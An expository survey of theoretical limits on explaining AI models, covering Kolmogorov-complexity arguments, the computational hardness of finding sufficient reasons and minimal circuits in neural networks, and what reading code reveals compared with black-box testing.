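2. The shortest program for the explanation would therefore also compute the model. But this program is shorter than the shortest program for the model, which is impossible.

The theorem is true, but it is little more than the definition of complexity. It doesn't establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or whether anyone will encounter them. Rao derives a "regulatory impossibility" from it, according to which no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. This requires the error to exceed any negligible amount once a model is complex enough, but he shows only that the largest error is at least as large as the smallest possible difference between two different outputs. That difference doesn't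 grow with the model's complexity, and it may be tiny if outputs are fine-grained numbers.

A spam filter might block every message containing one of ten words, except that for messages beginning with a certain 100-digit password, it looks up the verdict in an enormous random table. The table makes the filter hugely complex, but the ten-word rule is correct for every message an ordinary user will ever receive, so the rule's average error is practically zero. If "error" means average error, this is a counterexample to the regulatory conclusion. A regulator might still care a great deal about a secret password, however, and Rao's theorem is most useful as a reminder that a simple explanation always leaves room for such exceptions.

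Rao also estimates the length of approximate explanations for smooth functions, whose output changes only gradually with the inputs. One divides the space of inputs into small cubes and records one output for each cube. Take ten inputs between 0 and 1, an output that never changes by more than the distance between two inputs, and a tolerance of 0.1. Sixteen divisions per input are then enough, which gives 16^10 cubes, or about a trillion. Rao sees in this exponential growth a reason why models with many inputs are hard to explain. But the calculation gives a length that is always sufficient. Some smooth functions really do need descriptions that grow exponentially with the number of inputs, while the average of the ten inputs is just as smooth and fits on one line. (Rao states a lower limit for every smooth function as well, but it fails for a function that always returns the same value.)

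He also has a more hopeful result for smooth functions. If the inputs that actually occur lie on a lower-dimensional set, the exponent is the dimension of that set. If each item has 1,000 measurements but the data vary in only about ten independent ways, the exponent falls from 1,000 to about 10. The length of a good approximate explanation therefore depends as much on the inputs people care about as on the model.

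### Performance and the length of explanations

The quadrilemma in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* rests on an inequality that links the length of an explanation to how well the system performs. Suppose that a system gives the right output y a probability Q(y|x) when its input is x. Its log-perplexity is −log₂ Q(y|x), which is 0 bits if the system is certain of the right output and 10 bits if it gives it a probability of 1/1,024. A completely faithful explanation for the input x is a text from which a fixed program can compute the probability of every possible output to any precision. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. Averaged over the inputs and right outputs that occur in the system's environment,

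log-perplexity + length of the explanation in bits ≥ C(y|x),

up to a constant and a term that grows with the logarithm of the explanation's length. The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints the right output:

1. From the explanation, a computer works out the system's probabilities for all outputs.
2. A standard coding method uses these probabilities to give each output a codeword, with shorter codewords for likelier outputs. The codeword for y is at most a few bits longer than −log₂ Q(y|x).
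3. The explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoder together form a program that turns x into y. The logarithmic term covers the cost of marking where the explanation ends.
4. No program that turns x into y is shorter than C(y|x), so the combined length must be at least that much. Averaging over the environment gives the inequality.

Suppose the right answer to a prompt is a particular patternless string of 1,000 bits. A system that guesses at random has a log-perplexity of 1,000 bits, and the sentence "all strings of 1,000 bits are equally likely" explains it completely. A system that always gives the right answer has a log-perplexity of 0, but any completely faithful explanation of it takes about 1,000 bits because the explanation has to specify the string.

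The example depends on the answer always being the same string. If the right answer were a fresh series of 1,000 coin flips each time, even the best system would have a log-perplexity of 1,000 bits, and the inequality would hold with no explanation of the system. The paper makes this point in terms of entropy, the average uncertainty about the output for someone who knows the true probabilities. No system's average log-perplexity can be lower than the entropy, so the inequality would hold trivially if entropy replaced C(y|x), and it would imply nothing about explanations. Explanations have to be long when the system gets fixed, arbitrary detail right.

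The paper also shows that the complexity of the environment's probabilities would be the wrong measure. The true probabilities might follow a simple rule except at two obscure outputs, where they differ from it very slightly. Identifying these two outputs may take any number of bits, so the true probabilities can be arbitrarily complex. But a system that follows the simple rule has a short, completely faithful explanation and performs almost as well as any system could.

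For a single input, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output, because a program can contain the output and print it. If a chatbot always gives the same reply to a given prompt, "on this prompt it replies as follows", together with the reply, counts as a completely faithful explanation for that prompt. The paper notes that an explanation of the whole system must be at least as long as the explanation for any one input, up to a constant, but this only requires an explanation about as long as the longest reply.

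Treating a long list of prompts as a single input gives a stronger result from the same proof. Suppose a system correctly answers a million questions, and each answer contains 10 bits that nobody could work out from the questions or the other answers. A completely faithful explanation of the whole system must then have about 10 million bits. In this form, the inequality shows that a system with a lot of arbitrary knowledge has no short, complete description.

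Neither version gives a figure for a real language model, because nobody can compute the complexity of its environment. The paper recommends that researchers explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for an application instead of aiming for complete faithfulness, and that regulators assume explanations will always be incomplete.

### Long descriptions that people understand

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* treats shortness as necessary for interpretability because people can read and remember only so much. According to its appendix, a person reading at average speed without ever sleeping would get through about 4 billion bits of English text in a year, so a small model with a billion 16-bit weights would take four years to read. The appendix also gives the world record for memorizing digits of pi, which is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

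These figures show that nobody can hold a model's weights in mind. But some useful kinds of understanding don't require a short description. A telephone directory with two million patternless seven-digit numbers contains about 46 million bits, some two hundred times the memory record, yet anyone can understand it by knowing what the entries are and how to look one up.

Sophistication, a measure that Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s, makes this distinction precise. An object can be described in two parts, one for its structure and one for the remaining details. Its sophistication is the length of the shortest structural part in any such description whose total length is close to the minimum. A random string of a billion bits has a complexity of about a billion, but its sophistication is close to zero because its only structure is that it is a string of a billion bits. The telephone directory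 has low sophistication for the same reason.

If most of the bits in a language model store separate facts, its shortest description could be very long and its sophistication fairly low. An engineer might then understand how the model looks things up without knowing everything it has stored. If most of the bits describe how the parts of the model interact, the model is much harder to understand. Complexity doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the inequality for a million questions doesn't either. Sophistication is also uncomputable, and nobody knows its value for any large network.

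### Short descriptions that explain little

People also fail to understand some systems that have short descriptions. Some programs for chess and Go learn entirely by playing against themselves. The rules of the game, the layout of the network, the learning procedure and the seed of the random number generator together determine every weight, provided the computer does its arithmetic exactly the same way each time. All of this fits into a modest program. The trained network's complexity is therefore low even if it has a billion weights, and the training program is a completely faithful description of it. But someone who has read the whole program still can't say why the network chose a particular move.

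Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students learn to understand this code in ordinary courses. After training, the information the network uses to recognize objects is stored in millions of weights. They hope that researchers may one day find compact descriptions of how trained networks work, perhaps in a high-level language in which a person could write a Go player directly, without training a network, but they leave open whether this is possible.

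An image classifier's weights, however, depend on its training images as well as its training code, so the code alone is not a complete description of it. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* discusses the proposal to describe a network by its architecture, objective and learning algorithm, and calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact". A language model's weights also depend on its training text, which is usually much larger than the weights. The argument from short training programs therefore applies to systems trained by self-play but does not show that language models have short descriptions.

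A self-play program is a complete set of readable rules that determines how a very strong player behaves. This is enough to refute one of Cheng's claims, that rules cannot capture skill in general. Cheng, who also denies that readable rules could fully describe a language model, argues that skill consists of continuous, interdependent quantities, while language and rules are discrete. But a network on a digital computer is also discrete. Readers still have no quick way to get from the self-play rules to a particular move.

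In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of an object as the time the fastest program needs to produce it, among all programs nearly as short as the shortest one. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest description more or less contains the string itself. An object is deep if every program of nearly minimal length takes a very long time to produce it. A network trained by self-play seems to be deep, since the only short description anyone has requires the computer to repeat millions of games. Nobody has proved that it is, and another program might be just as short and much faster.

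Depth explains why the training program is a poor explanation. To predict from it how the network will answer one move, a reader has to repeat the whole training, which takes vastly more computation than running the network. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count this computation. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* lists this omission among its limitations, along with its restriction to completely faithful explanations.

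None of these limits applies to a true statement about part of a system's behaviour. For example, "This decision would have been the same whatever the applicant's age" takes very few bits to write down, even if the system has billions of weights. But finding and verifying such a statement may take a lot of computation.

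## The cost of explaining a decision or isolating the parts behind it

Suppose a lender's program approves a loan if the applicant has an income and also has savings or a guarantor. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the program computes f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), where x1 stands for income, x2 for savings and x3 for a guarantor. An applicant with the input (1,1,0) has an income and savings but no guarantor, and gets the loan. Explaining this decision is easy because the three variables have only eight possible combinations of values. If the lender used a neural network with a thousand input variables, computing an explanation might take far too long.

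Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turned three such questions into exact computational problems:

- Minimum change. How few inputs have to change before the decision changes? For (1,1,0) the answer is one, since the applicant would lose the loan without the income, and also without the savings.
- Minimum sufficient reason. A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. The income and the savings together form one, because the guarantor then makes no difference. No single value is enough, so the smallest sufficient reason has size two.
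- Counting completions. If we know only some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? For an applicant with an income, there are four ways to fill in the other two inputs, and three of them lead to a loan. If all four are equally likely, the applicant's chance is 75 per cent.

### Decision trees, single units and networks

Barceló and colleagues asked these questions about three kinds of model. A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the inputs in which no path repeats a question, and a decision tree is a decision diagram whose branches never rejoin. A perceptron is a single unit that adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. A multilayer network passes the inputs through several layers of units, and each unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The table gives Barceló and colleagues' results,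 where "complete" means among the hardest problems in the class.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes alter the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
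| How many completions lead to a yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The minimum change is easy to find in a decision tree. One pass through the tree finds the leaf with the opposite verdict whose path has the fewest answers that differ from the applicant's.

Ranking a perceptron's inputs by how much each supports the present decision, then flipping them from the top until the output changes, gives the smallest change that reverses the decision. The unit in the earlier example outputs 1 when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52. If A = B = 1 and C = 0, the sum is 2.10. Flipping A lowers it by 1.15, C by 1.05 and B by 0.95. Flipping A alone leaves 0.95, still above the threshold, but flipping both A and C leaves −0.10, so the minimum change is two inputs. The same ranking yields a smallest sufficient reason, here A = 1 and C = 0.

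No such ranking works for a multilayer network, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Barceló and colleagues prove that minimum change is hard by a reduction from the vertex cover problem. An example of that problem is posting guards at as few of a town's junctions as possible so that every street has a guard on at least one end. Barceló and colleagues build a network with one input per junction that outputs 1 exactly when every street has at least one end whose input is 1. If all the inputs are 0, the network outputs 0, and the smallest number of inputs that must change to make the output 1 equals the smallest number of guards that cover the town. A fast general method for minimum change would therefore also solve vertex cover fast, and vertex cover is NP-complete.

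Sufficient reasons are harder still to find for networks, because one must find a set of input values that guarantees the decision however the other inputs are filled in. Even checking a proposed reason is coNP-complete. If a network has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs and the reason fixes 700 of them, there are 2^300 ways to fill in the rest. A rejected applicant who is told that seven facts alone decided the outcome may therefore have no feasible way to confirm it.

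As the table shows, finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree, which is surprising because decision trees are the standard example of a readable model. Trees are still readable, because the answers along an applicant's path through the tree are already a sufficient reason, although a shorter one may exist and be hard to find. A tree that asks at most ten questions therefore always provides a sufficient reason with at most ten values.

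Counting completions is also hard for a perceptron, but not as hard as it looks from the table. If the weights are whole numbers of modest size, a standard method counts the completions quickly. For any weights, a polynomial-time method can approximate the count as closely as one likes. Under the usual assumptions, no polynomial-time method can do either for multilayer networks.

Barceló and colleagues call one kind of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls into a lower complexity class for the first kind. By this measure, multilayer networks are less interpretable than decision diagrams for every question in the table. How decision diagrams compare with perceptrons depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues claim only that this notion of interpretability agrees fairly well with what people in the field already believed, not that it is the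 right one.

Another limitation of the measure is that it compares running time with the size of the model, and a decision tree may have to be much larger than a network that computes the same function. For example, a network of modest size can compute whether an odd number of its 300 inputs are 1. A decision tree for this needs 2^300 leaves, so a method that takes polynomial time in the size of the tree is useless.

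### Shallow and deep networks

All the hardness results for multilayer networks in the table hold even with only a few layers. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) strengthened one of them by proving that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even with a single layer between the inputs and the output. So the usual complexity classes do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones.

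Barceló and colleagues found a difference by using parameterized complexity, which measures how the time needed to solve a problem depends on one chosen quantity. In the guard problem, finding the best placement for k guards takes about 2^k steps times the size of the map, so placing ten guards is feasible even in a large city. Problems like this, where the time grows explosively only with the chosen quantity, are called fixed-parameter tractable.

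The clique problem, which asks whether some k people in a crowd all know each other, seems to differ from the guard problem. The running time of every known method grows as the number of people raised to a power that increases with k. A crowd of 1,000 contains about 2.6 × 10^23 groups of ten. Most theorists believe that no method can solve the clique problem with the kind of running time that the guard problem has.

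Theorists sort problems that seem to lack such a method into a series of classes, each presumably harder than the last. Barceló and colleagues show that minimum change, with the number of changes as the chosen quantity, moves up one such series as networks get deeper. If the classes really are different, the problem is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, provided the weights have few digits. This supports the common belief that shallow networks are easier to interpret, but only weakly, because the problem is already hard for them.

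### Reasons that hold most of the time

A sufficient reason must guarantee the decision for every possible combination of the other inputs, including unrealistic ones. In a large network, even the smallest sufficient reason may therefore include nearly all the inputs. A probabilistic sufficient reason only has to preserve the decision with at least a given probability when the remaining inputs are random. At a threshold of 75 per cent, income alone is such a reason for the applicant with input (1,1,0).

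Reasons that allow exceptions are shorter but harder to find. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, credit Wäldchen and colleagues (2021) with the first result of this kind, which shows that finding these probabilistic reasons is NP^PP-hard for classifiers that are logical formulas made of clauses. NP^PP contains the problems whose yes-answers a checker could confirm in polynomial time if it got instant answers to questions like "do more than half of all inputs make this circuit output 1?". The checker needs that help because it has to find out how often the decision survives, which is a counting problem. NP^PP includes the entire polynomial hierarchy. The hardness extends to neural networks because they can imitate any such formula.

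Another difficulty is that adding a fact can make the decision less certain. If we know only that our applicant has an income, the chance of approval is 3/4. If we add that there is no guarantor, it falls to 1/2. This cannot happen with exact reasons, because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when values are added. We can therefore find a sufficient reason that contains no smaller one by starting with all the input values and going through them one at a time, dropping each value whose removal leaves the decision fixed. For a network, each step requires solving a coNP-complete problem. This method can fail for probabilistic reasons, because a set may stop being a reason whichever single value is dropped and still contain a smaller reason. According to Bassan and colleagues, Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding a probabilistic reason that contains no smaller one is NP-hard even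 for decision trees.

### Questions about one decision and about the whole model

Bassan and colleagues also study global questions, which are about the whole model. An exact global sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values always determine the decision, whatever they are. In earlier work from 2024, Bassan and others proved that every model has exactly one minimal such set, made up of all the inputs that can ever change the decision. For the lender's program, the set contains all three inputs. For a large network, it may well contain every input too, so the answer is often uninformative.

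The 2026 paper replaces "always" with an average, which measures how often the decision stays the same when we pick an applicant at random, keep the chosen inputs and redraw the rest. If all eight combinations of inputs to the lender's program are equally likely, keeping only the income preserves the decision 81 per cent of the time, and keeping the income and the savings preserves it 87.5 per cent of the time. Bassan and colleagues prove that keeping another input never lowers this average, so dropping inputs one at a time works again. If the average is taken over a fixed dataset, the method takes polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time. The corresponding question about a single decision is NP-hard for neural networks and for tree ensembles, which are collections of decision trees that vote.

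The gap is even wider when the goal is the smallest set. Bassan and colleagues consider sets of features that, when altered, change the decision with a given probability. For the global question, a simple method finds a set that exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with the number of examples in the dataset, provided the features are independent. For a single decision, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one example.

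A question about the whole model is easier than one about a single applicant partly because an average tolerates failures, so a few unusual applicants hardly affect it. The efficient method also relies on collected examples and provides no guarantee about inputs missing from the dataset, so it would be of little use to a regulator worried about rare cases.

Tree ensembles, like neural networks, can be hard to analyze. A logical formula with m clauses of three literals each can be turned into an ensemble by making each clause a small tree that tests at most three variables, then adding m − 1 trees that always vote no. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees votes yes exactly when every clause is satisfied, so finding an input that the ensemble accepts means satisfying the formula, which is NP-hard. A person could read any one of the trees in seconds and still be unable to tell whether the ensemble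 ever accepts an input. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when ensembles can be explained efficiently.

*Additive Models Explained* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to additive models, which score each input separately and add up the scores. If the inputs are all 0 or 1 and the sum has to reach a threshold, an additive model is a perceptron. Its smallest sufficient reasons are then easy to find, but counting its completions exactly is #P-complete.

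### Finding the units behind an output

Interpretability researchers also want to know which parts of a network produce a given behaviour. Many work from the hypothesis that small subnetworks carry out a network's abilities. A subnetwork, or "circuit", is a subset of the network's units together with the connections among them. Adolfi and colleagues call a subnetwork sufficient for an input if deleting all the other units leaves the output for that input unchanged. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so the interesting problem is to find a sufficient subnetwork of limited size.

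They prove results for many versions of this problem. In the table, "patching" means that a set of units keeps the activity it had on one input while the rest of the network processes another.

| Question about a multilayer network | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient subnetwork with at most u units? | NP-complete | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
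| How many such subnetworks are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can deleting at most u units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k units carry over the output of another input? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most k units that overlaps every sufficient subnetwork? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the deletion of any k units from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

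For a single input, a sufficient subnetwork is easy to check, because one only has to run it once. For all inputs, the question is whether there is a subnetwork whose output matches the full network's on every input, and this combination of "there is" and "every" puts it in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The question about a single input can be translated into satisfiability, so Adolfi and colleagues suggest answering it with existing programs that solve many satisfiability problems in practice. No similar translation exists for the question about all inputs unless the second level is no harder than NP.

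### How a network can hide a clique

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small sufficient subnetwork is hard by a reduction from the clique problem. Suppose we want to know whether some four people in a group of ten all know each other, and the group has 20 pairs of acquaintances. We build a network with four layers:

1. The first layer is a single input unit.
2. The second layer has one unit for each person. All ten switch on when the input is 1.
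3. The third layer has one unit for each pair of acquaintances. It switches on only if the units for both people are on.
4. The last layer is a single output unit. It outputs 1 only if at least six pair units are on, because four people who all know each other form six pairs.

The network has 32 units, and it outputs 1 when its input is 1. Suppose we want a sufficient subnetwork with at most 12 units. It must contain the input unit, the output unit and at least six pair units, which leaves room for at most four person units. Each pair unit needs both of its people, and four people can form six pairs of acquaintances only if they all know each other. So such a subnetwork exists exactly when the group contains a clique of four, meaning four people who all know each other. The same construction works for groups and cliques of any size, so a fast general method for finding smallest sufficient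 subnetworks would also find cliques fast.

This network has only four layers, a single input, and connection weights that are all 0 or 1, so making networks shallow or restricting their weights doesn't make the problem easy. Limiting the size of the subnetwork doesn't help either, because that size depends only on the size of the clique, and the clique problem is hard even when clique size is the parameter. (This last result assumes that the clique problem is not fixed-parameter tractable, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.) The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the total number of units, because one can try every subnetwork, but this takes about four billion trials for 32 units and 2^300 for 300 units.

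The example also shows that someone can understand everything a network does without knowing which of its units are dispensable. When the input is 0, no person or pair unit switches on, so the network outputs 0. The network therefore copies its input. That describes its behaviour completely, and anyone can use it to predict the output without calculation. The hard part is determining which units are dispensable, so the theorem is limited to a particular kind of knowledge about the inside of a network.

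### Approximate answers

Adolfi and colleagues rule out several kinds of approximation for finding the smallest subnetwork, assuming P ≠ NP or related conjectures. No polynomial-time method can always come within a fixed number of units of the minimum size, and no family of such methods can get within any desired percentage of it. They also rule out polynomial-time methods that are wrong only in a very small number of cases, polynomial-time methods that are right with high probability on every network, and methods that are always right and usually fast.

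These results do not rule out a method that always finds a subnetwork at most three times the minimum size. For the network with ten people, such a subnetwork is very easy to find. Any six pair units, together with the people they connect and the input and output units, form a subnetwork of at most 18 units. This is more than 12, but for most purposes it is just as good an explanation. The theorems also do not rule out a method that fails on one network in a hundred, because "a very small number of cases" means far fewer than that.

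Adolfi and colleagues also define a relaxed version of the problem that is easy to solve. They call a sufficient subnetwork quasi-minimal if it contains at least one known unit whose deletion changes the output. To find one, they put the units in any order and imagine deleting them one after another. The output is right at the start and wrong once all the units are gone. They test the halfway point, then continue with the second half of the deletions if the output is still right, or the first half if it is wrong. The remaining stretch of deletions always starts with the output right and ends with it wrong, so the search narrows to a single unit whose deletion makes the output wrong. For a million units, this takes about 20 tests.

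The guarantee is weak, however. If the first deletion changes the output, the search may return the entire network, because the entire network then counts as quasi-minimal. The method still establishes that one unit matters in the remaining subnetwork, which can help an experimenter who wants to intervene on the network.

Some other questions are easy to answer. Running the network on two lists of inputs identifies all the units that respond strongly to one list and weakly to the other. Trying every combination shows whether an output stays the same no matter which k units are deleted from a given set, and a set of 20 units has only about a million subsets.

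### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimality with a network of six units. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and its output is the XOR of all six units, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The units compute the following:

- v1 is x2.
- v2 and v3 are both x1.
- v4 and v5 are both x1 XOR x2.
- v6 is x2 XOR x2, which is always 0.

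Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the output is x2. A subnetwork is faithful here if the XOR of its units equals x2 for all four inputs.

| Kind of minimality | Condition on a faithful subnetwork | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Deleting some particular unit makes it unfaithful | All six units |
| Locally minimal | Deleting any single unit makes it unfaithful | v1, v2, v3 |
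| Subset-minimal | Deleting any group of units makes it unfaithful | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful subnetwork of the whole network has fewer units | v1 |

The six units are quasi-minimal because the network fails without v1, even though v6 does nothing. (Hadad and colleagues use v1 to v5 as their example, but that set is also locally minimal.) In the set v1, v2, v3, the units v2 and v3 only cancel each other, so both can be deleted together. But the set fails if any single unit is removed, so someone who tested the units one by one would conclude that all three are needed. The set v2, v4 contains no smaller faithful subnetwork, but it is twice as large as v1 alone.

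The number of tests needed to find a quasi-minimal subnetwork grows with the logarithm of the number of units. To find a locally minimal one, Hadad and colleagues go through the units repeatedly, deleting whatever they can, until no single unit can be deleted. The number of tests can grow with the square of the number of units, so 1,000 units might require up to a million tests. Each test takes little computation if the subnetwork has to match the network only on a few inputs. If the subnetwork has to match on a whole continuous range of inputs, as Hadad and colleagues require in their experiments, each test is a hard problem for a verification program.

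Local and subset minimality coincide if adding units to a faithful subnetwork never makes it unfaithful. Under this condition, if a faithful subnetwork contained a smaller faithful one, units could be added to the smaller one until it lacked only one unit of the larger. It would still be faithful, so testing single deletions from the larger one would have revealed it. The XOR network violates this condition because v1 alone is faithful, but v1 and v2 together are not. The same lack of monotonicity makes probabilistic reasons hard to find.

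Even unlimited computing time would not settle which minimal subnetwork in the example best explains what the network does. One reads x2 directly, while another computes x1 and x1 XOR x2 and combines them to recover x2. Both are faithful, and the complete network contains both. Cardinal minimality would select v1, but a shorter explanation is not necessarily a better one. Someone who knew only about v1 would not learn that v2 and v4 can replace it once v3 and v5 are also deleted.

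### What the theorems assume

The hardness results apply to methods that must work for every possible network, with arbitrary weights. The proofs use networks built by hand to encode a graph or a formula. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have structure that makes the problem easier, though they interpret the experiments so far as evidence against this. Their theorems also concern multilayer perceptrons. Transformers contain these networks as components, so the results are relevant to finding individual units in language models. But researchers often look for larger parts, such as whole attention heads, which are far fewer in number.

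The theorems also require exact agreement between the subnetwork and the network, or between the decision before and after the other inputs change, but relaxing this requirement doesn't remove the worst case. The clique network outputs only 0 or 1, so allowing an error of 0.4 in the output makes no difference. It has only two possible inputs, so allowing errors on a third of them makes no difference either. For sufficient reasons, allowing exceptions even raises the complexity class. Tolerance may still help a great deal with particular networks.

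The requirement that the subnetwork or reason be as small as possible matters more. Without a limit on size, both problems are trivial, because the whole network is a sufficient subnetwork and the whole input is a sufficient reason. Hadad and colleagues note that the literature generally treats smaller subnetworks as easier to interpret. This is plausible when the choice is between 12 units and 12,000, but hardly anyone's understanding depends on the difference between 12 and 13. The hardness proofs for subnetworks depend on such small differences. Bassan and colleagues' results for probabilistic reasons behind a single decision are stronger, since they rule out feasibly approximating the smallest size within any bounded factor. The claim that short explanations are infeasible to find is therefore better supported for explanations based on inputs than for those based on parts of the network.

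### If P equals NP

Most of these results assume P ≠ NP. If P = NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse into P. There would then be polynomial-time methods for checking a sufficient reason and for finding minimum changes, smallest sufficient reasons and smallest sufficient subnetworks, both for one input and for all inputs. These methods might still be too slow to use. The reductions would still be correct, but they would no longer show that these problems are hard.

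Nobody has proved that P = NP would make exact counting problems in #P easy, although it would allow polynomial-time methods to approximate the counts as closely as one likes. The NP^PP-hard search for probabilistic reasons might also remain hard even if P = NP.

Even a very fast method for finding explanations could not make every explanation short. If a network outputs 1 when an odd number of its 1,000 inputs are 1, changing any one input reverses the decision. The smallest sufficient reason for each decision therefore contains all 1,000 input values.

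## What reading a program's code can and cannot reveal

An investigator with black-box access to a system can only run it on chosen inputs and look at the outputs. One with white-box access can also read the code or the weights. Researchers who study neural networks from the inside assume that they will learn more from the weights than from tests. For a reader with limited time, whether this is true depends on the kind of program, and for circuits in general it is an open problem.

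Suppose we want to know whether a circuit with 300 inputs ever outputs 1. With black-box access, confirming that it never does takes 2^300 queries, because any untried input might give 1. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) note in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* that choosing the queries at random saves at most a constant factor and that even a quantum computer needs about 2^150. If we can read the circuit, the question becomes satisfiability, which can be solved in polynomial time only if P = NP. According to *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011), most researchers believe that any method needs time exponential in the number of inputs, but nobody has proved this.

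For some simple kinds of program, we know whether reading the code helps. In a decision diagram, no path repeats a question, so the diagram outputs 1 on some input exactly when a path leads from the start to a "yes". A reader can find such a path quickly, while a tester may need exponentially many queries, so white-box access provably helps. The lender's program in the previous section, "x1 AND (x2 OR x3)", is a formula that uses only AND and OR and contains each input once. Impagliazzo and colleagues cite a method that reconstructs any such formula from a number of queries that grows only like n², so reading the formula adds little.

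### Virtual black-box obfuscation

An obfuscator is a program that rewrites other programs so that they compute the same function but are hard to read. The most ambitious version, virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that anyone with black-box access to the program could efficiently work out anything that an efficient reader can learn from the rewritten code. Black-box access means being able to run the program on chosen inputs and see the outputs, but not read the code.

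Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can rewrite every program so that its code reveals only what running it would. They constructed programs whose code reveals something that no feasible number of runs would, however anyone rewrites it without changing what the program does.

A simplified version uses a program P that contains two secret random numbers, a and b, of 100 digits each. P has two modes. In number mode, it takes a number and outputs b if that number is a, and 0 otherwise. In program mode, it takes the text of another program, runs that program in number mode with a as the input for a large but limited number of steps, and outputs "yes" if the result is b and "no" otherwise. A second program, P0, is the same except that its number mode always outputs 0. Can an investigator tell whether a given program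 is P or P0?

1. A tester with black-box access would have to guess a to get anything but 0 in number mode. To get a "yes" in program mode, the tester would have to write a program that turns a into b without knowing either number. So the outputs are practically always 0 and "no" for both programs.
2. A reader with the code can give the program its own text in program mode. P outputs "yes" because P turns a into b, while P0 outputs "no".
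3. Obfuscation doesn't help. Any rewritten version of P still turns a into b and still outputs "yes" when it receives a program that does so.

Turing's proof about the halting problem gives a program its own text as input. A Boolean circuit cannot take its own text as input because the text is too long to fit. Barak and colleagues solved this problem by building circuits that let someone reading the code run it gate by gate on encrypted values.

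The theorem implies that reading a program's code can sometimes reveal facts that testing the program cannot, and that no rewriting of the code can remove them. However, the programs in the proof are contrived. The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for all programs, but a particular useful program might still have a version whose code reveals no more than its inputs and outputs do.

### The Black-Box Hypothesis

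The same paper contains a conjecture that points the other way. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable. The same statement for circuits, with "NP-hard" in place of "undecidable", fails because some non-trivial properties are easy to check. For example, running a circuit once shows whether it outputs 1 when all its inputs are 0.

Barak and colleagues noticed that this check doesn't require the code, and they conjectured that the same is true of every easily decided property that depends only on the function a circuit computes. Their "scaled-down Rice's theorem" is now called the Black-Box Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that if a randomized polynomial-time method can decide such a property for every circuit by reading the circuit, another can decide it with queries alone. The query method also gets an upper limit on the circuit's size, so that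 the two running times are comparable.

The example of P and P0 doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a method has to be right about every circuit, and giving a program its own text only works for a special family. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs), the hypothesis is false when the reader may assume that the circuit belongs to that family. Someone who studies a trained neural network also knows that it comes from a special family, so even a proof of the hypothesis would not show that reading trained weights is pointless.

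Nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true. It implies P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, someone reading the code could decide satisfiability in polynomial time, while someone who could only run the program would still need exponentially many queries. Proving the hypothesis is therefore at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

Impagliazzo and colleagues show that refuting the hypothesis is probably hard as well. A counterexample would be a property that readers can decide efficiently and testers cannot. For a large class of such properties, they turn the reader's method into a surprisingly fast method for satisfiability. The simplest case is the property "the circuit outputs 1 on an odd number of its possible inputs". Suppose a reader could decide this quickly. The reader could then find out whether any circuit C ever outputs 1:

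1. A randomized technique that Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani published in 1986 turns C into a short list of circuits. If C never outputs 1, none of these circuits does either. If C sometimes outputs 1, then with a probability of at least one half, some circuit on the list outputs 1 on exactly one input.
2. The reader checks each circuit on the list for the property. Zero is even and one is odd, so a "yes" proves that C outputs 1 somewhere.
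3. If every answer is "no", the reader repeats the procedure with fresh random choices. After 20 failures, the chance that C outputs 1 on some input and the procedure missed it is less than one in a million.

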